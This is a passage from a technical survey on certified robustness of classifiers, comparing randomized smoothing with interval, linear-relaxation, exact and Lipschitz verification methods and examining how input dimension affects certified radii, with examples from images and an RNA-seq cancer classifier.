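A valid certificate would make this impossible. Yet the attack succeeded on more than half of the certificates for random linear classifiers, up to 23% of those for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% of those for a neural network certified by a verification program. These figures count a perturbation as inside the radius if its length, as computed by ordinary software, is within the radius. When the attack also had to allow for rounding in the length, it succeeded less often but still found violations.

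The paper proposes computing the radius with interval arithmetic. Each calculation returns a lower and an upper limit, rounded outwards so that the true value always lies between them, and the program reports the lower limit of the radius. Subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't reliable, because the error depends on the data and on the number of operations. In the experiments, the error ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 1,000, and some attacks worked even after the radius was reduced by 0.1.

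For randomized smoothing, this accounts for rounding in the lower bound and in σΦ⁻¹, but not in the noise. The radius theorem requires that any noisy copy of x could also be a noisy copy of x + δ. A computer's noise takes only finitely many values, so after rounding, the two sets of copies may differ in their last digits. A base classifier whose output depended on those digits could distinguish the two inputs, and the theorem would fail for it. A trained network is unlikely to depend on such digits, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every f.

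### Systems that use few votes

The certificate applies to the ideal classifier g, but a deployed system may draw only 100 votes per input. If it returns the most common answer, it can differ from g even without an attack. When the two leading classes have shares of 0.55 and 0.45, the less common class gets a majority of 100 votes about 13% of the time. With 1,000 votes, this falls below 0.1%.

PREDICT prevents most such errors by abstaining, but Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit the abstentions. Take the earlier example with σ = 0.5, a lower bound of 0.989 and a certified radius of 1.145. A perturbation of length 1.1 can't change g's answer, but it may reduce the winner's share to

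Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.989) − 1.1/0.5) = Φ(0.09) = 0.536

With that share, PREDICT abstains more than 99% of the time if it uses 100 votes. The attacker has then stopped the system from answering, though without making it give a wrong answer. With 10,000 votes, PREDICT would almost always answer.

If more votes are too expensive, a smaller radius can guarantee a clear majority. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying the distance within which the winner stays ahead by some margin. The half-space argument gives this distance directly. To keep the winner's share at or above a level s, the perturbation must be no longer than

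σ(Φ⁻¹(lower bound) − Φ⁻¹(s))

For s = 0.8, the radius in the example falls from 1.145 to 0.724. Within this smaller radius, PREDICT abstains less than 1% of the time even with 100 votes.

When a system answers this way, the certificate for x may be false, or PREDICT may return the wrong class for x + δ. If each failure has a probability of at most 0.001, the union bound limits the probability of either to 0.002. This bound requires fresh noise for every query, which Zargarbashi and colleagues also assume. If an attacker knew the noise vectors in advance, the vote would be a deterministic function of the input, and the attacker could search for a perturbation that makes the vote wrong for those vectors.

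## Sampling compared with analytic bounds

An analytic bound is a guarantee that a program computes from a model's weights and structure. It involves no random noise, so it has no failure probability, and it applies to the model itself rather than to a smoothed version. But the program has to work out how every operation in the model acts on a whole ball of inputs. For most models it can only do this approximately, and the approximations shrink the certified radius.

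### Interval bounds

The simplest analytic method is interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for each input, computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take, and uses those ranges as the inputs to the next layer. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network answers "A" if the score is positive. Suppose that x = (3, 1) and that each input can change by up to 0.5:

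| Quantity | Value at (3, 1) | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| h₁ | 4 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| h₂ | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| score | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The true score never falls below 0.5, but the computed interval includes negative values, so the method can't certify the answer. The lower bound of −0.5 combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. No input gives both values, because h₁ = 3 requires x₁ = 2.5 and h₂ = 3 requires x₁ = 3.5. x₁ cancels out of the score, which is 2x₂ − 0.5 throughout this box.

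Intervals record the range of each value but not the relations between values. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval bound is −1 to 1.

To certify an l2 radius r, the method encloses the ball in a box that extends r along each axis. The lower bound on the score is 1.5 − 4r, which is positive for r < 0.375. The exact robust radius is 0.75, twice as large.

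### Why larger networks have looser intervals

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses this gap for networks with only linear layers. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices of two layers, and let |W| be the matrix of absolute values of W. If every input can change by ε, an output can change by at most ε times its row sum in |W₂W₁|. Interval bounds give ε times its row sum in |W₂||W₁|, which can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling. In the example above, the two row sums are 2 and 4.

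Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the true width to the interval width the tightness, which is 0.5 here. They proved that, for random weights, tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units in the hidden layer. With 500 hidden units it is 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times the true width. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. For four layers with 500 units in each hidden layer, it is at most 0.003, so the interval is more than 300 times the true width.

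Interval bounds also become looser as the number of inputs grows. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) considers layers that apply a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. With n coordinates, the box that encloses such a layer's output is wider than the input box by a factor of about √(2n/π), which is 113 for 20,000 genes. Several orthogonal layers in a row are equivalent to a single orthogonal matrix, so the best possible box for their output is still only 113 times wider than the input box. Interval bounds apply the factor at every layer, so after three layers their box is about 12,700 times wider than the best possible one.

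Enclosing an l2 ball in a box loosens the bound further. For a unit that gives equal weight to 20,000 inputs, the box allows a change √20,000 ≈ 141 times as large as the ball does.

These calculations use random weights, and training can change the result considerably. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer network, allowing changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. They measured certified accuracy with a verifier more precise than interval bounds.

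| Training method | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Interval bounds on small boxes inside the allowed range | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Interval bounds on the full range | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Training a network on interval bounds makes the bounds nearly exact but lowers the network's ordinary accuracy. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), interval bounds proved that one such network's error rate was at most 2.92% when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. A much slower solver proved a limit of 2.23%. Interval bounds are therefore useful for networks trained on them, but nearly useless for a network already trained another way.

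### Linear relaxations

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. It works as follows:

1. Compute the range of inputs that each ReLU unit can receive.
2. Find two straight lines for each unit, one that is never above the ReLU on this range and one that is never below it.
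3. Substitute these lines backwards from the score to the network's inputs, using the upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight. This gives a linear function of x that is never above the score.
4. Compute the minimum of this function over the ball, which is its value at x minus r times the l2 length of its weight vector.
5. Search for the largest r at which the minimum is still positive.

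If a unit's input stays positive or stays negative, the ReLU is a straight line over that range and both bounds match it exactly. In the example, both units receive only positive inputs for any r below 1.41, so CROWN finds the exact radius of 0.75.

Linear bound propagation loses precision at ReLU units whose input range crosses zero. If the range is −1 to 1, the upper bound is a line that rises from 0 to 1, so it equals 0.5 at an input of 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. A larger perturbation ball makes more input ranges cross zero, and errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next.

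For a network with m layers of n units, the computing time grows as m²n³, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight. On a handwritten-digit network with four layers of 1,024 units, Zhang and colleagues certified an average l2 radius of 0.23 in 3.8 seconds on one processor core. On a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 units, the average radius was 0.05 and the computation took 72 seconds. Each radius was certified against only one randomly chosen wrong class, so the radius against all classes can be smaller.

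### Exact verification

An exact verifier avoids the error at a unit that crosses zero by treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases, since the unit is linear in each. With k such units there can be 2ᵏ combinations of cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30. Because the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

*Reluplex* (2017) is an early exact verifier, which its developers tested on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. According to Zhang and colleagues, Reluplex can take several hours to find the exact radius for one example on a network with five inputs and 300 units.

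Newer verifiers split cases only where necessary. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds, splits a unit into its two cases, recomputes the bounds, and drops every case they settle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first in the annual competition. Each problem has a time limit, and a tool that doesn't finish scores nothing for that problem. One entrant, NNV, also includes a sampling method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

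### Products of Lipschitz constants

The fourth approach limits how fast the score can change. If a score changes by at most L per unit of l2 distance, a two-class model with score s at x gives the same answer for all inputs within l2 distance |s|/L of x. For several classes, Brau and colleagues give a radius equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by (√2·L).

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU layer has a constant of at most 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the network. In the example, each of the two layers has a constant of √2, so L is 2 and the radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75, which is exact.

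The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant, because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100 and the certified radius is 100 times too small.

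Orthogonal matrices solve this problem because they preserve distances, so every layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. To use them, developers have to build the network from such layers before training it. Even then, the certificate is exact only if the score falls at the maximum rate all the way from x to the decision boundary.

### Classifiers that only answer queries

All of these methods need the weights and a rule for bounding every operation, whereas randomized smoothing only needs to query f on noisy inputs. For the two-input network, 100,000 votes with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 would certify a radius of about 0.74 for the smoothed classifier.

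Smoothing treats a classifier as a single function f, which matters for models that aren't neural networks. A tree ensemble combines decision trees that compare features with thresholds. Its output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A committee of different models may need a different bounding method for each member, and a commercial service may not reveal its weights.

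CanID, an RNA-seq classifier for childhood cancers, shows how many parts such a function can have. Putnam, Gout and colleagues (2025), in *CanID*, describe these steps for a new tumour:

1. Take the read counts of 17,061 protein-coding genes and convert each to log2(count+1).
2. Apply quantile normalization, which ranks the genes by expression and replaces each value with a stored reference value for its rank.
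3. Estimate technical differences between batches of samples and subtract them.
4. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the genes to 69 features for solid tumours or 340 for blood cancers. Each feature is a weighted sum of gene values.
5. Run five classifiers: linear discriminant analysis, a support vector machine, a small neural network, logistic regression and a random forest.
6. Combine their outputs with another logistic regression, and return a class only if its confidence is above a threshold.

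In an outside cohort, CanID correctly classified 98.9% of 451 solid tumours and 92.0% of the blood cancer samples that passed the threshold.

This pipeline has no ready analytic bound. Quantile normalization depends only on ranks, so a tiny change that swaps the ranks of two nearly equal genes also swaps their reference values. The random forest's output can also jump after a tiny change. The verifiers in the competition take neural networks in a standard file format, so someone would have to derive a bound for each of CanID's other steps and combine the bounds without losing too much precision. Smoothing treats the whole pipeline as f, with "below the threshold" as one more class it can return.

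### Two conditions for certifying a pipeline

The certificate covers changes at the point where the noise enters, so the noise must come before every step that the certificate is meant to cover. Adding noise to CanID's 69 PCA features covers changes to those features but not to the gene values, because a small change in those values may cause a jump in the normalization step and so a large change in the features. Adding noise to the log-transformed counts before normalization covers all the later steps, but the radius then measures changes to the log values, not to the counts themselves.

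The preprocessing of one sample must also not depend on the other samples, because the radius theorem requires the same f at x and at x + δ. If a laboratory recomputes the batch correction for every new batch, a tumour's label depends on which other tumours are in the batch. A certificate from one batch then doesn't apply to the same tumour in another. Normalizing the noisy copies together would make their votes depend on each other, but the lower bound on pA assumes that the votes are independent.

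CanID satisfies this condition. Putnam and colleagues learn the reference values, batch correction and PCA weights from the training data and then freeze them, so the program can process each new tumour, or each noisy copy, on its own.

Meeting both conditions makes a certificate valid, but its radius may still be small. CanID's training doesn't include Gaussian noise, so its vote shares under noise could be low.

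### Models that don't need sampling

For a two-class linear model, which is common in genomics, sampling is a waste of computation, because the distance formula already gives the exact radius. With more than two classes, the exact radius is the smallest value of

(s_A − s_j) / ‖w_A − w_j‖₂

over all rival classes j, where s is a class's score and w its weight vector. The formula still works if fixed centring, scaling or PCA comes before the linear classifier, since the combined model is also linear in the gene values. It stops working if the pipeline includes quantile normalization.

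Some non-linear models can be smoothed without sampling. A decision stump is a tree with a single split, which compares one feature with a threshold and returns one of two values. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022), Horváth, Müller and colleagues compute the exact vote share of an ensemble that averages many stumps. The noise is independent in each coordinate, so stumps that use different features give independent outputs.

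Take three stumps on three genes, each of which votes for A if its gene is above a threshold. Let σ be 0.5, with the first two genes 0.5 above their thresholds and the third 0.25 below. The probabilities of a vote for A under noise are Φ(1) = 0.841, 0.841 again and Φ(−0.5) = 0.309. At least two of the three vote for A with probability

0.841² + 2 × 0.841 × 0.159 × 0.309 = 0.790

The certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.790), or 0.40, with no failure probability.

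The algorithm keeps a table with the probability of every possible total and updates it one feature at a time, because listing every combination would be impossible with hundreds of stumps. It rounds the stumps' outputs to a grid to keep the table small. With an ensemble of more than 500 stumps, certifying about 2,000 images took 1.2 seconds.

On a task that separates handwritten 2s from 6s, the method certified 89.6% of images at an l2 radius of 0.8, compared with 23.0% for the best earlier method. On a similar task with 1s and 5s, its average certified radius was 33% larger than that of smoothing with 100,000 votes, because computing the vote share exactly removes the limit that a finite number of votes puts on the radius.

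The method doesn't extend to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees. Those trees share features in more complicated ways, so their outputs are no longer independent, and a random forest like CanID's would normally still need sampling.

### Lipschitz networks at a billion parameters

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the strongest case against sampling for image classifiers. Earlier Lipschitz networks were mostly small and did poorly on ImageNet. LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, shifts of features between neighbouring positions, and absolute values, none of which can increase the distance between two inputs. The training algorithm updates the orthogonal matrices directly, which takes little enough computation to train models with one and two billion parameters.

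Hu and colleagues trained a separate model of each size for each of two l2 radii on ImageNet:

| Model | Radius | Accuracy with no perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.14 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion parameters | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.0 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 billion parameters | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1.0. But smoothing is still well ahead. At the same radius, Cohen and colleagues reached 37% in 2019 with a much smaller network, and Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 64% in 2025. Smoothing also leads on CIFAR-10, where the best LipNeXt model certifies 55.8% of images at radius 0.42, while the best smoothed classifier certifies 71% at the larger radius of 0.5.

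The first of Hu and colleagues' two objections to smoothing is that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is unacceptable in security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. This is only partly right, since making α, the allowed false-certificate rate, much smaller barely reduces the radius for the same number of votes. Rounding attacks on a neural-network verifier have also shown that deterministic certificates can be false in practice.

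Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is the amount of computation smoothing requires. LipNeXt certifies an image with one run of the network, while smoothing takes thousands or tens of thousands, so most studies of smoothing test at most 1,000 images. A Lipschitz network may be worth the lower accuracy for someone who can train a new network and needs a certificate for every input immediately.

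### Which guarantee suits which model

*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that interval bounds require as much computation as two runs of the network. The table compares this with the other methods.

| Model and method | Guarantee | Cost per input | Access needed | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, closed formula | exact radius | one formula | weights | none |
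| Small ReLU network, exact verification | exact answer, if the program finishes | seconds to hours | weights and structure | none, but it may run out of time |
| Network trained for interval bounds | deterministic lower bound | two runs | weights, and control of training | lost relations between units |
| Medium-sized network, CROWN | deterministic lower bound | seconds to about a minute | weights and structure | straight lines at units that cross zero |
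| Lipschitz network | deterministic lower bound | one run | weights, and control of design and training | score changes more slowly than the limit |
| Stump ensemble, exact smoothing | deterministic lower bound for the smoothed model | under a millisecond | thresholds and output values | worst case for the given vote share |
| Any other classifier, smoothing by sampling | lower bound for the smoothed model, with failure probability α | typically 1,000 to 100,000 runs | queries only | worst case for the given vote share, and a finite number of votes |

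## What high dimension does to the certificate

The radius formula σΦ⁻¹(pA) does not contain the number of inputs d, but many researchers write that randomized smoothing suffers from a "curse of dimensionality", and some state that the certified l2 radius shrinks as 1/√d. These statements are compatible because the underlying results are for different norms and different quantities are held fixed as d grows.

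### Noise seventy times longer than the radius

Each of the d coordinates of the noise has an average square of σ², so the squared length of the noise vector averages σ²d. Its length is therefore close to σ√d, which is 70.7 for 20,000 genes and σ = 0.5. The standard deviation of the length is about σ/√2, or 0.35, so nearly all noisy copies lie at a distance of 69.6 to 71.8 from x. A certified radius of 1 is about 1.4% of that distance.

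The base classifier f can still classify noisy inputs correctly because the noise is spread over 20,000 perpendicular directions. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 along any single direction, as in the slab example. If f's answer depends on only ten perpendicular directions, the noise that affects it has a length of about 0.5 × √10, or 1.6. A perturbation δ points in a single direction, so the radius theorem compares its length with σ rather than σ√d.

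Take a classifier that compares a tumour x with two average expression profiles, a and b, and picks the nearer one. The noise ε adds ‖ε‖², about 5,000, to both squared distances, so this term cancels when the classifier compares them:

‖x + ε − a‖² − ‖x + ε − b‖² = ‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² + 2ε·(b − a)

The only noise left is the part along the line between the two profiles.

### One hundred informative genes among 20,000

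A linear classifier shows when extra genes do harm. Suppose 100 genes distinguish two cancer types, and each has a weight of 1 and contributes 0.5 to a tumour's score. The score is 50 and the l2 length of the weight vector is √100 = 10, so the tumour is 50/10 = 5 from the decision boundary. Smoothing doesn't change this distance, as the earlier check on linear classifiers showed.

If we add 19,900 uninformative genes with weights of 1 or −1, whose contributions to this tumour's score cancel out, the score is still 50. But the weight vector then has length √20,000 = 141.4, so the distance falls to 0.35. With σ = 0.5, the vote share drops from almost 1 to 0.76. An adversary can now make a tiny change to each of 20,000 genes, all pushing the score the same way.

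The damage depends on the size of the useless weights:

| Size of each uninformative weight | Length of the weight vector | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 17.3 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 71.2 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 141.4 | 0.35 |

Together, 19,900 weights of 0.1 reduce the radius by 42%, even though each is only a tenth as large as the weights of 1. The same number of weights of 0.01 would reduce it by 1%. Regularization shrinks the useless weights by adding a penalty for large weights to the training loss, and gene selection sets weights to exactly zero by removing their genes.

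Training on noisy copies is a form of regularization. For a linear model with a squared-error loss, averaging over the noise adds exactly σ²‖w‖₂² to the loss of each example. With σ = 0.5, this penalty is 25 for the 100-gene classifier and 5,000 for the 20,000-gene classifier.

Selecting too few genes also shrinks the radius. If m informative genes each contribute 0.5 with a weight of 1, the distance to the decision boundary is 0.5m/√m = 0.5√m, which is 2.5 for 25 genes, 5 for 100 and 10 for 400. Adding genes therefore increases the l2 radius when they carry independent evidence about the class, and reduces it when they carry none but the classifier still gives them weight.

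### Converting an l2 radius to other norms

Changing each of d coordinates by ε > 0 gives a perturbation of l2 length ε√d, so an l2 radius R guarantees an l∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 1 and 20,000 genes, the l∞ radius is about 0.0071 per gene.

The l2 and l∞ norms belong to a family. For a number p ≥ 1, the lp norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and it approaches the largest single change as p grows. For p ≥ 2, an l2 radius R guarantees an lp radius of

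R / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

| Norm | Divisor for d = 20,000 | Guaranteed radius when R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 1 | 1 |
| l4 | 11.9 | 0.084 |
| l∞ | 141.4 | 0.0071 |

For p below 2 no divisor is needed, because the lp norm of a change is never smaller than its l2 norm.

If a classifier uses only m of the genes, changes to the other genes have no effect, so we can divide its l2 radius by √m to get a guaranteed l∞ radius. The classifier with 100 genes has an l2 radius of 5, which guarantees an l∞ radius of 5/√100 = 0.5. This is also its exact l∞ radius, since changing all 100 genes by 0.5 brings the score to zero. Dividing by √20,000 would give only 0.035.

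For photographs, dividing by √d greatly reduces the change per pixel value that the certificate covers. A common test of image classifiers allows every pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Covering this takes an l2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, and 12.2 on ImageNet, which has 150,528. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of at most 3.81σ, so σ on ImageNet would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range of a pixel.

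### Impossibility results for norms above l2

Could some other noise do better for l∞? Three papers from 2020 proved that it can't do much better, each under different assumptions.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric distribution. For a large class of such distributions and any p above 2, it proves that the largest certifiable lp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). Gaussian noise with the conversion above already achieves this rate.

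Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. They allowed any noise distribution but required it to protect every possible base classifier. Whenever the top two vote shares differ by more than some gap γ, the smoothed classifier must keep its answer for all changes with an lp norm of up to r. For l∞, their argument runs as follows:

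1. The noise around x and the noise around x + δ must overlap heavily for every allowed δ. Otherwise someone could build a base classifier that tells the two apart and changes the vote.
2. Heavy overlap requires the noise to be spread out along δ by an amount proportional to the length of δ.
3. The allowed changes form a cube, whose corners are r√d from its centre. At least d/2 perpendicular directions lead to points that far away, and the noise has to be spread out along each of them.
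4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared spreads add up to a total proportional to r²d², or r²d per coordinate.

The noise in a typical coordinate therefore has to grow as √d. The general theorem states that the average squared length of the noise is at least

r² d^(2 − 2/p) (1 − γ) / (800γ²)

For ImageNet, with a change of 8 per pixel value and a gap of 0.5, this means a typical noise of at least 0.61 per value on the 0–1 scale, whatever the noise distribution. The standard certificate with Gaussian noise needs σ = 18 here. The two values are far apart because of the factor of 800, but both grow as √d. Blum and colleagues therefore consider dividing an l2 radius by √d an almost optimal way to certify l∞.

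Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, objected that a need for large noise is only indirect evidence, because a classifier might still work under that noise. They proved directly that, when d is large, a certificate that uses only the vote shares can't certify non-trivial accuracy for lp radii beyond the order of d^(1/p − 1/2). The result holds for every smoothing distribution, including one that varies from input to input.

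They made a similar objection to *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which found Gaussian noise nearly optimal for both l2 and l∞. The Gaussian noise required exceeds the theoretical minimum by a factor that grows only as √(log d). But the paper defines robustness through a divergence between noise distributions, and a limit on that divergence doesn't imply a limit on ordinary certified radii.

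None of these theorems implies that the l2 radius must shrink with d. The exponent 1/2 − 1/p is zero at p = 2, so the factor containing d is 1. The corners of a cube with fixed side length move away from its centre as d grows, while every point on the surface of an l2 ball of radius R stays at distance R from its centre.

### The claim that the l2 radius shrinks too

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, do claim a curse of dimensionality for l2. For continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin, they derived the upper limit

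R < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹( pA / (1 − 5×10⁻⁷) )

where Ψ⁻¹(q) is the length that a share q of the noise vectors stay below. The factor 1/√d looks like a curse, but for Gaussian noise Ψ⁻¹ is close to σ√d, and the two square roots cancel. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the limit is 2.57 for CIFAR-10, 2.53 for 20,000 genes and 2.51 for ImageNet. All three are close to 5σ, which is more than 100,000 votes can certify anyway.

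The limit shrinks if σ shrinks. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the curse with a graph in which σ = 1/√d. This keeps the length of the noise vector at about 1, so each coordinate gets less noise as d grows. With 20,000 inputs, σ would be about 0.007.

A fixed σ is closer to how people use smoothing, and the evidence for that case shows little effect of dimension. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared vote shares on 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet pictures. With σ = 0.5 for both, the distributions of vote shares were very similar, so the l2 radii were too. The l∞ radii were smaller for the larger images because the l∞ radius is the l2 radius divided by √d.

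### What a single vote share leaves out

If the l2 radius grew as √d, the l∞ radius would stay constant. The impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues rules out such growth only for certificates based on vote shares alone, so researchers have tried certificates that use more information.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* argues that the weakness lies in the certificates and not in the smoothed classifiers. Its example uses noise drawn uniformly from a ball around x. The wrong class fills a narrow cone whose tip is at x, so nearly all noisy copies get the right answer, and they still do after x moves. The certificate can't use this. It has to assume that everything outside the original ball belongs to the wrong class. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so moving a ball of fixed size by a fixed distance leaves almost no overlap. The share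 that the certificate guarantees then falls towards zero although the true share stays near 1. (A ball of fixed size again means less noise per coordinate as d grows.)

The paper also tests for this weakness. If a wider noise ball gives the correct class a higher vote share, the certificate from the narrower ball must be too small. This happened for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. In principle, querying f with many different noise distributions gives a certificate arbitrarily close to the exact answer, but the number of distributions required by the general proof grows exponentially with d.

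### Double sampling

Li and colleagues prove that, with only one extra noise distribution, the certified l2 radius grows as √d if f meets a "concentration" condition. The condition is that f gives the right answer for all noise shorter than T, the median length of a Gaussian noise vector (about σ√d), except on a set of probability zero.

The smoothing noise is a generalized Gaussian, whose density is the ordinary one multiplied by ‖ε‖^(−2k), with k just below d/2 and σ rescaled to keep the average squared length the same. Ordinary noise vectors in high dimensions all have nearly the same length, while these vary widely. The certificate works like this:

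1. Measure the vote share of the correct class under the generalized Gaussian noise.
2. Measure it again under the same noise restricted to lengths below T. If the condition holds, this share is 1.
3. Find the worst base classifier that matches both shares. It has to return the correct class everywhere within T of x, which excludes the half-space from the ordinary proof.
4. Find how far x can move before the correct class might lose its majority.

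The radius grows with √d because more than half of the generalized noise vectors, about 57% with the setting used for ImageNet, are shorter than T. Random noise in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to δ, so after x moves by δ, the squared distance from the old x to a noisy copy is roughly ‖ε‖² + ‖δ‖². ‖δ‖ can therefore grow in proportion to σ√d before half of the copies lie outside the ball of radius T around the old x.

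For large enough d, the theorem guarantees an l2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. If d = 20,000 is large enough, this lower bound is 1.41 for σ = 0.5. In the l∞ norm, the lower bound is 0.02σ for any large enough d, which is 0.01 for σ = 0.5.

The condition is extremely strong. For 20,000 genes, T is about 71, so f itself must have no region of errors within distance 71 of x. That is 50 times the radius the theorem certifies for g. A linear classifier whose boundary is 5 from x doesn't meet the condition. A neural network with an adversarial example at distance 1 doesn't meet it either if it also misclassifies a small region around that example, even if random noise would almost never land there.

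Li and colleagues checked the condition on 100 ImageNet images by adding noise of various lengths. For a significant portion of the images, a well-trained network was almost always correct for noise of length up to about σ√d. Errors were therefore rare under random noise, but the theorem requires them to have probability zero, which no finite sample can establish. When they replaced the perfect accuracy assumed by the theorem with the lower bound from a finite sample, the certified radius's growth with √d soon faded in their simulations, though the radius stayed larger than the standard one.

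The experiments split the usual 100,000 votes evenly between the two distributions. For networks trained with noise augmentation, double sampling raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 25.5% to 34.1% on handwritten digits, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet. Both figures in each pair use generalized Gaussian noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise with the best training methods and the standard certificate did about as well as double sampling or slightly better.

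Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, provide an indirect test of the condition on real networks. They replaced the square in the exponent of the noise density by another power η. If the concentration condition holds, theory predicts that values of η below 2 give a larger radius in most settings. On ImageNet they found the opposite:

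| Smoothing noise, with double sampling | Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Generalized, η = 0.25 | 0.0% |
| Generalized, η = 1 | 13.1% |
| Generalized, η = 2 (the original method) | 18.8% |
| Generalized, η = 8 | 20.7% |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 21.5% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that real classifiers don't fully meet the condition. Part of the drop at small η may come from training all the networks on noise with η = 2, but that can't explain why η = 8 and ordinary Gaussian noise beat η = 2. They suspect that ordinary Gaussian noise is the upper limit for the family. If so, the noise that the √d theorem relies on is a disadvantage in practice.

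### Smoothing two halves of the input

Xia and colleagues divide the input instead. (Their method is also called dual randomized smoothing, but it has nothing to do with the later method of that name, which picks σ for each input.) They cut an image into blocks of two by two pixels and send one diagonal of each block to one half-image and the other diagonal to a second. A separate classifier votes on noisy copies of each half, and the class with the largest sum of vote shares wins. If the winner has shares p₁ and p₂ that add up to at least 1, the certified radius is

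R = (σ/√2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

To change the result, an adversary has to lower the sum of the two shares to 1, so the lengths of the changes to the two halves must add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The l2 length of the whole change is smallest when the changes to the two halves are equally long, which gives the factor 1/√2 in the radius. With two shares of 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.91, compared with 0.64 for a single share of 0.9.

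That comparison assumes that half an image is as easy to classify as a whole one. If the whole image has a share of 0.9, splitting increases the radius only if each half has a share above 0.82. For the linear classifier with 100 informative genes, splitting leaves the radius at 5. Each half has 50 genes and a distance to the boundary of 0.5√50 = 3.54, and (3.54 + 3.54)/√2 = 5. The method therefore relies on redundancy, and neighbouring pixels are highly redundant. Genes have no spatial layout, so someone would have to find groups of genes that rise and fall together and divide each group between the halves.

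On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 48.4% to 52.0% with noise augmentation and from 54.0% to 58.4% with a training method that rewards consistent answers under noise. On CIFAR-10, the gains at the same radius were 7.8 percentage points with noise augmentation and 2.0 with the consistency method.

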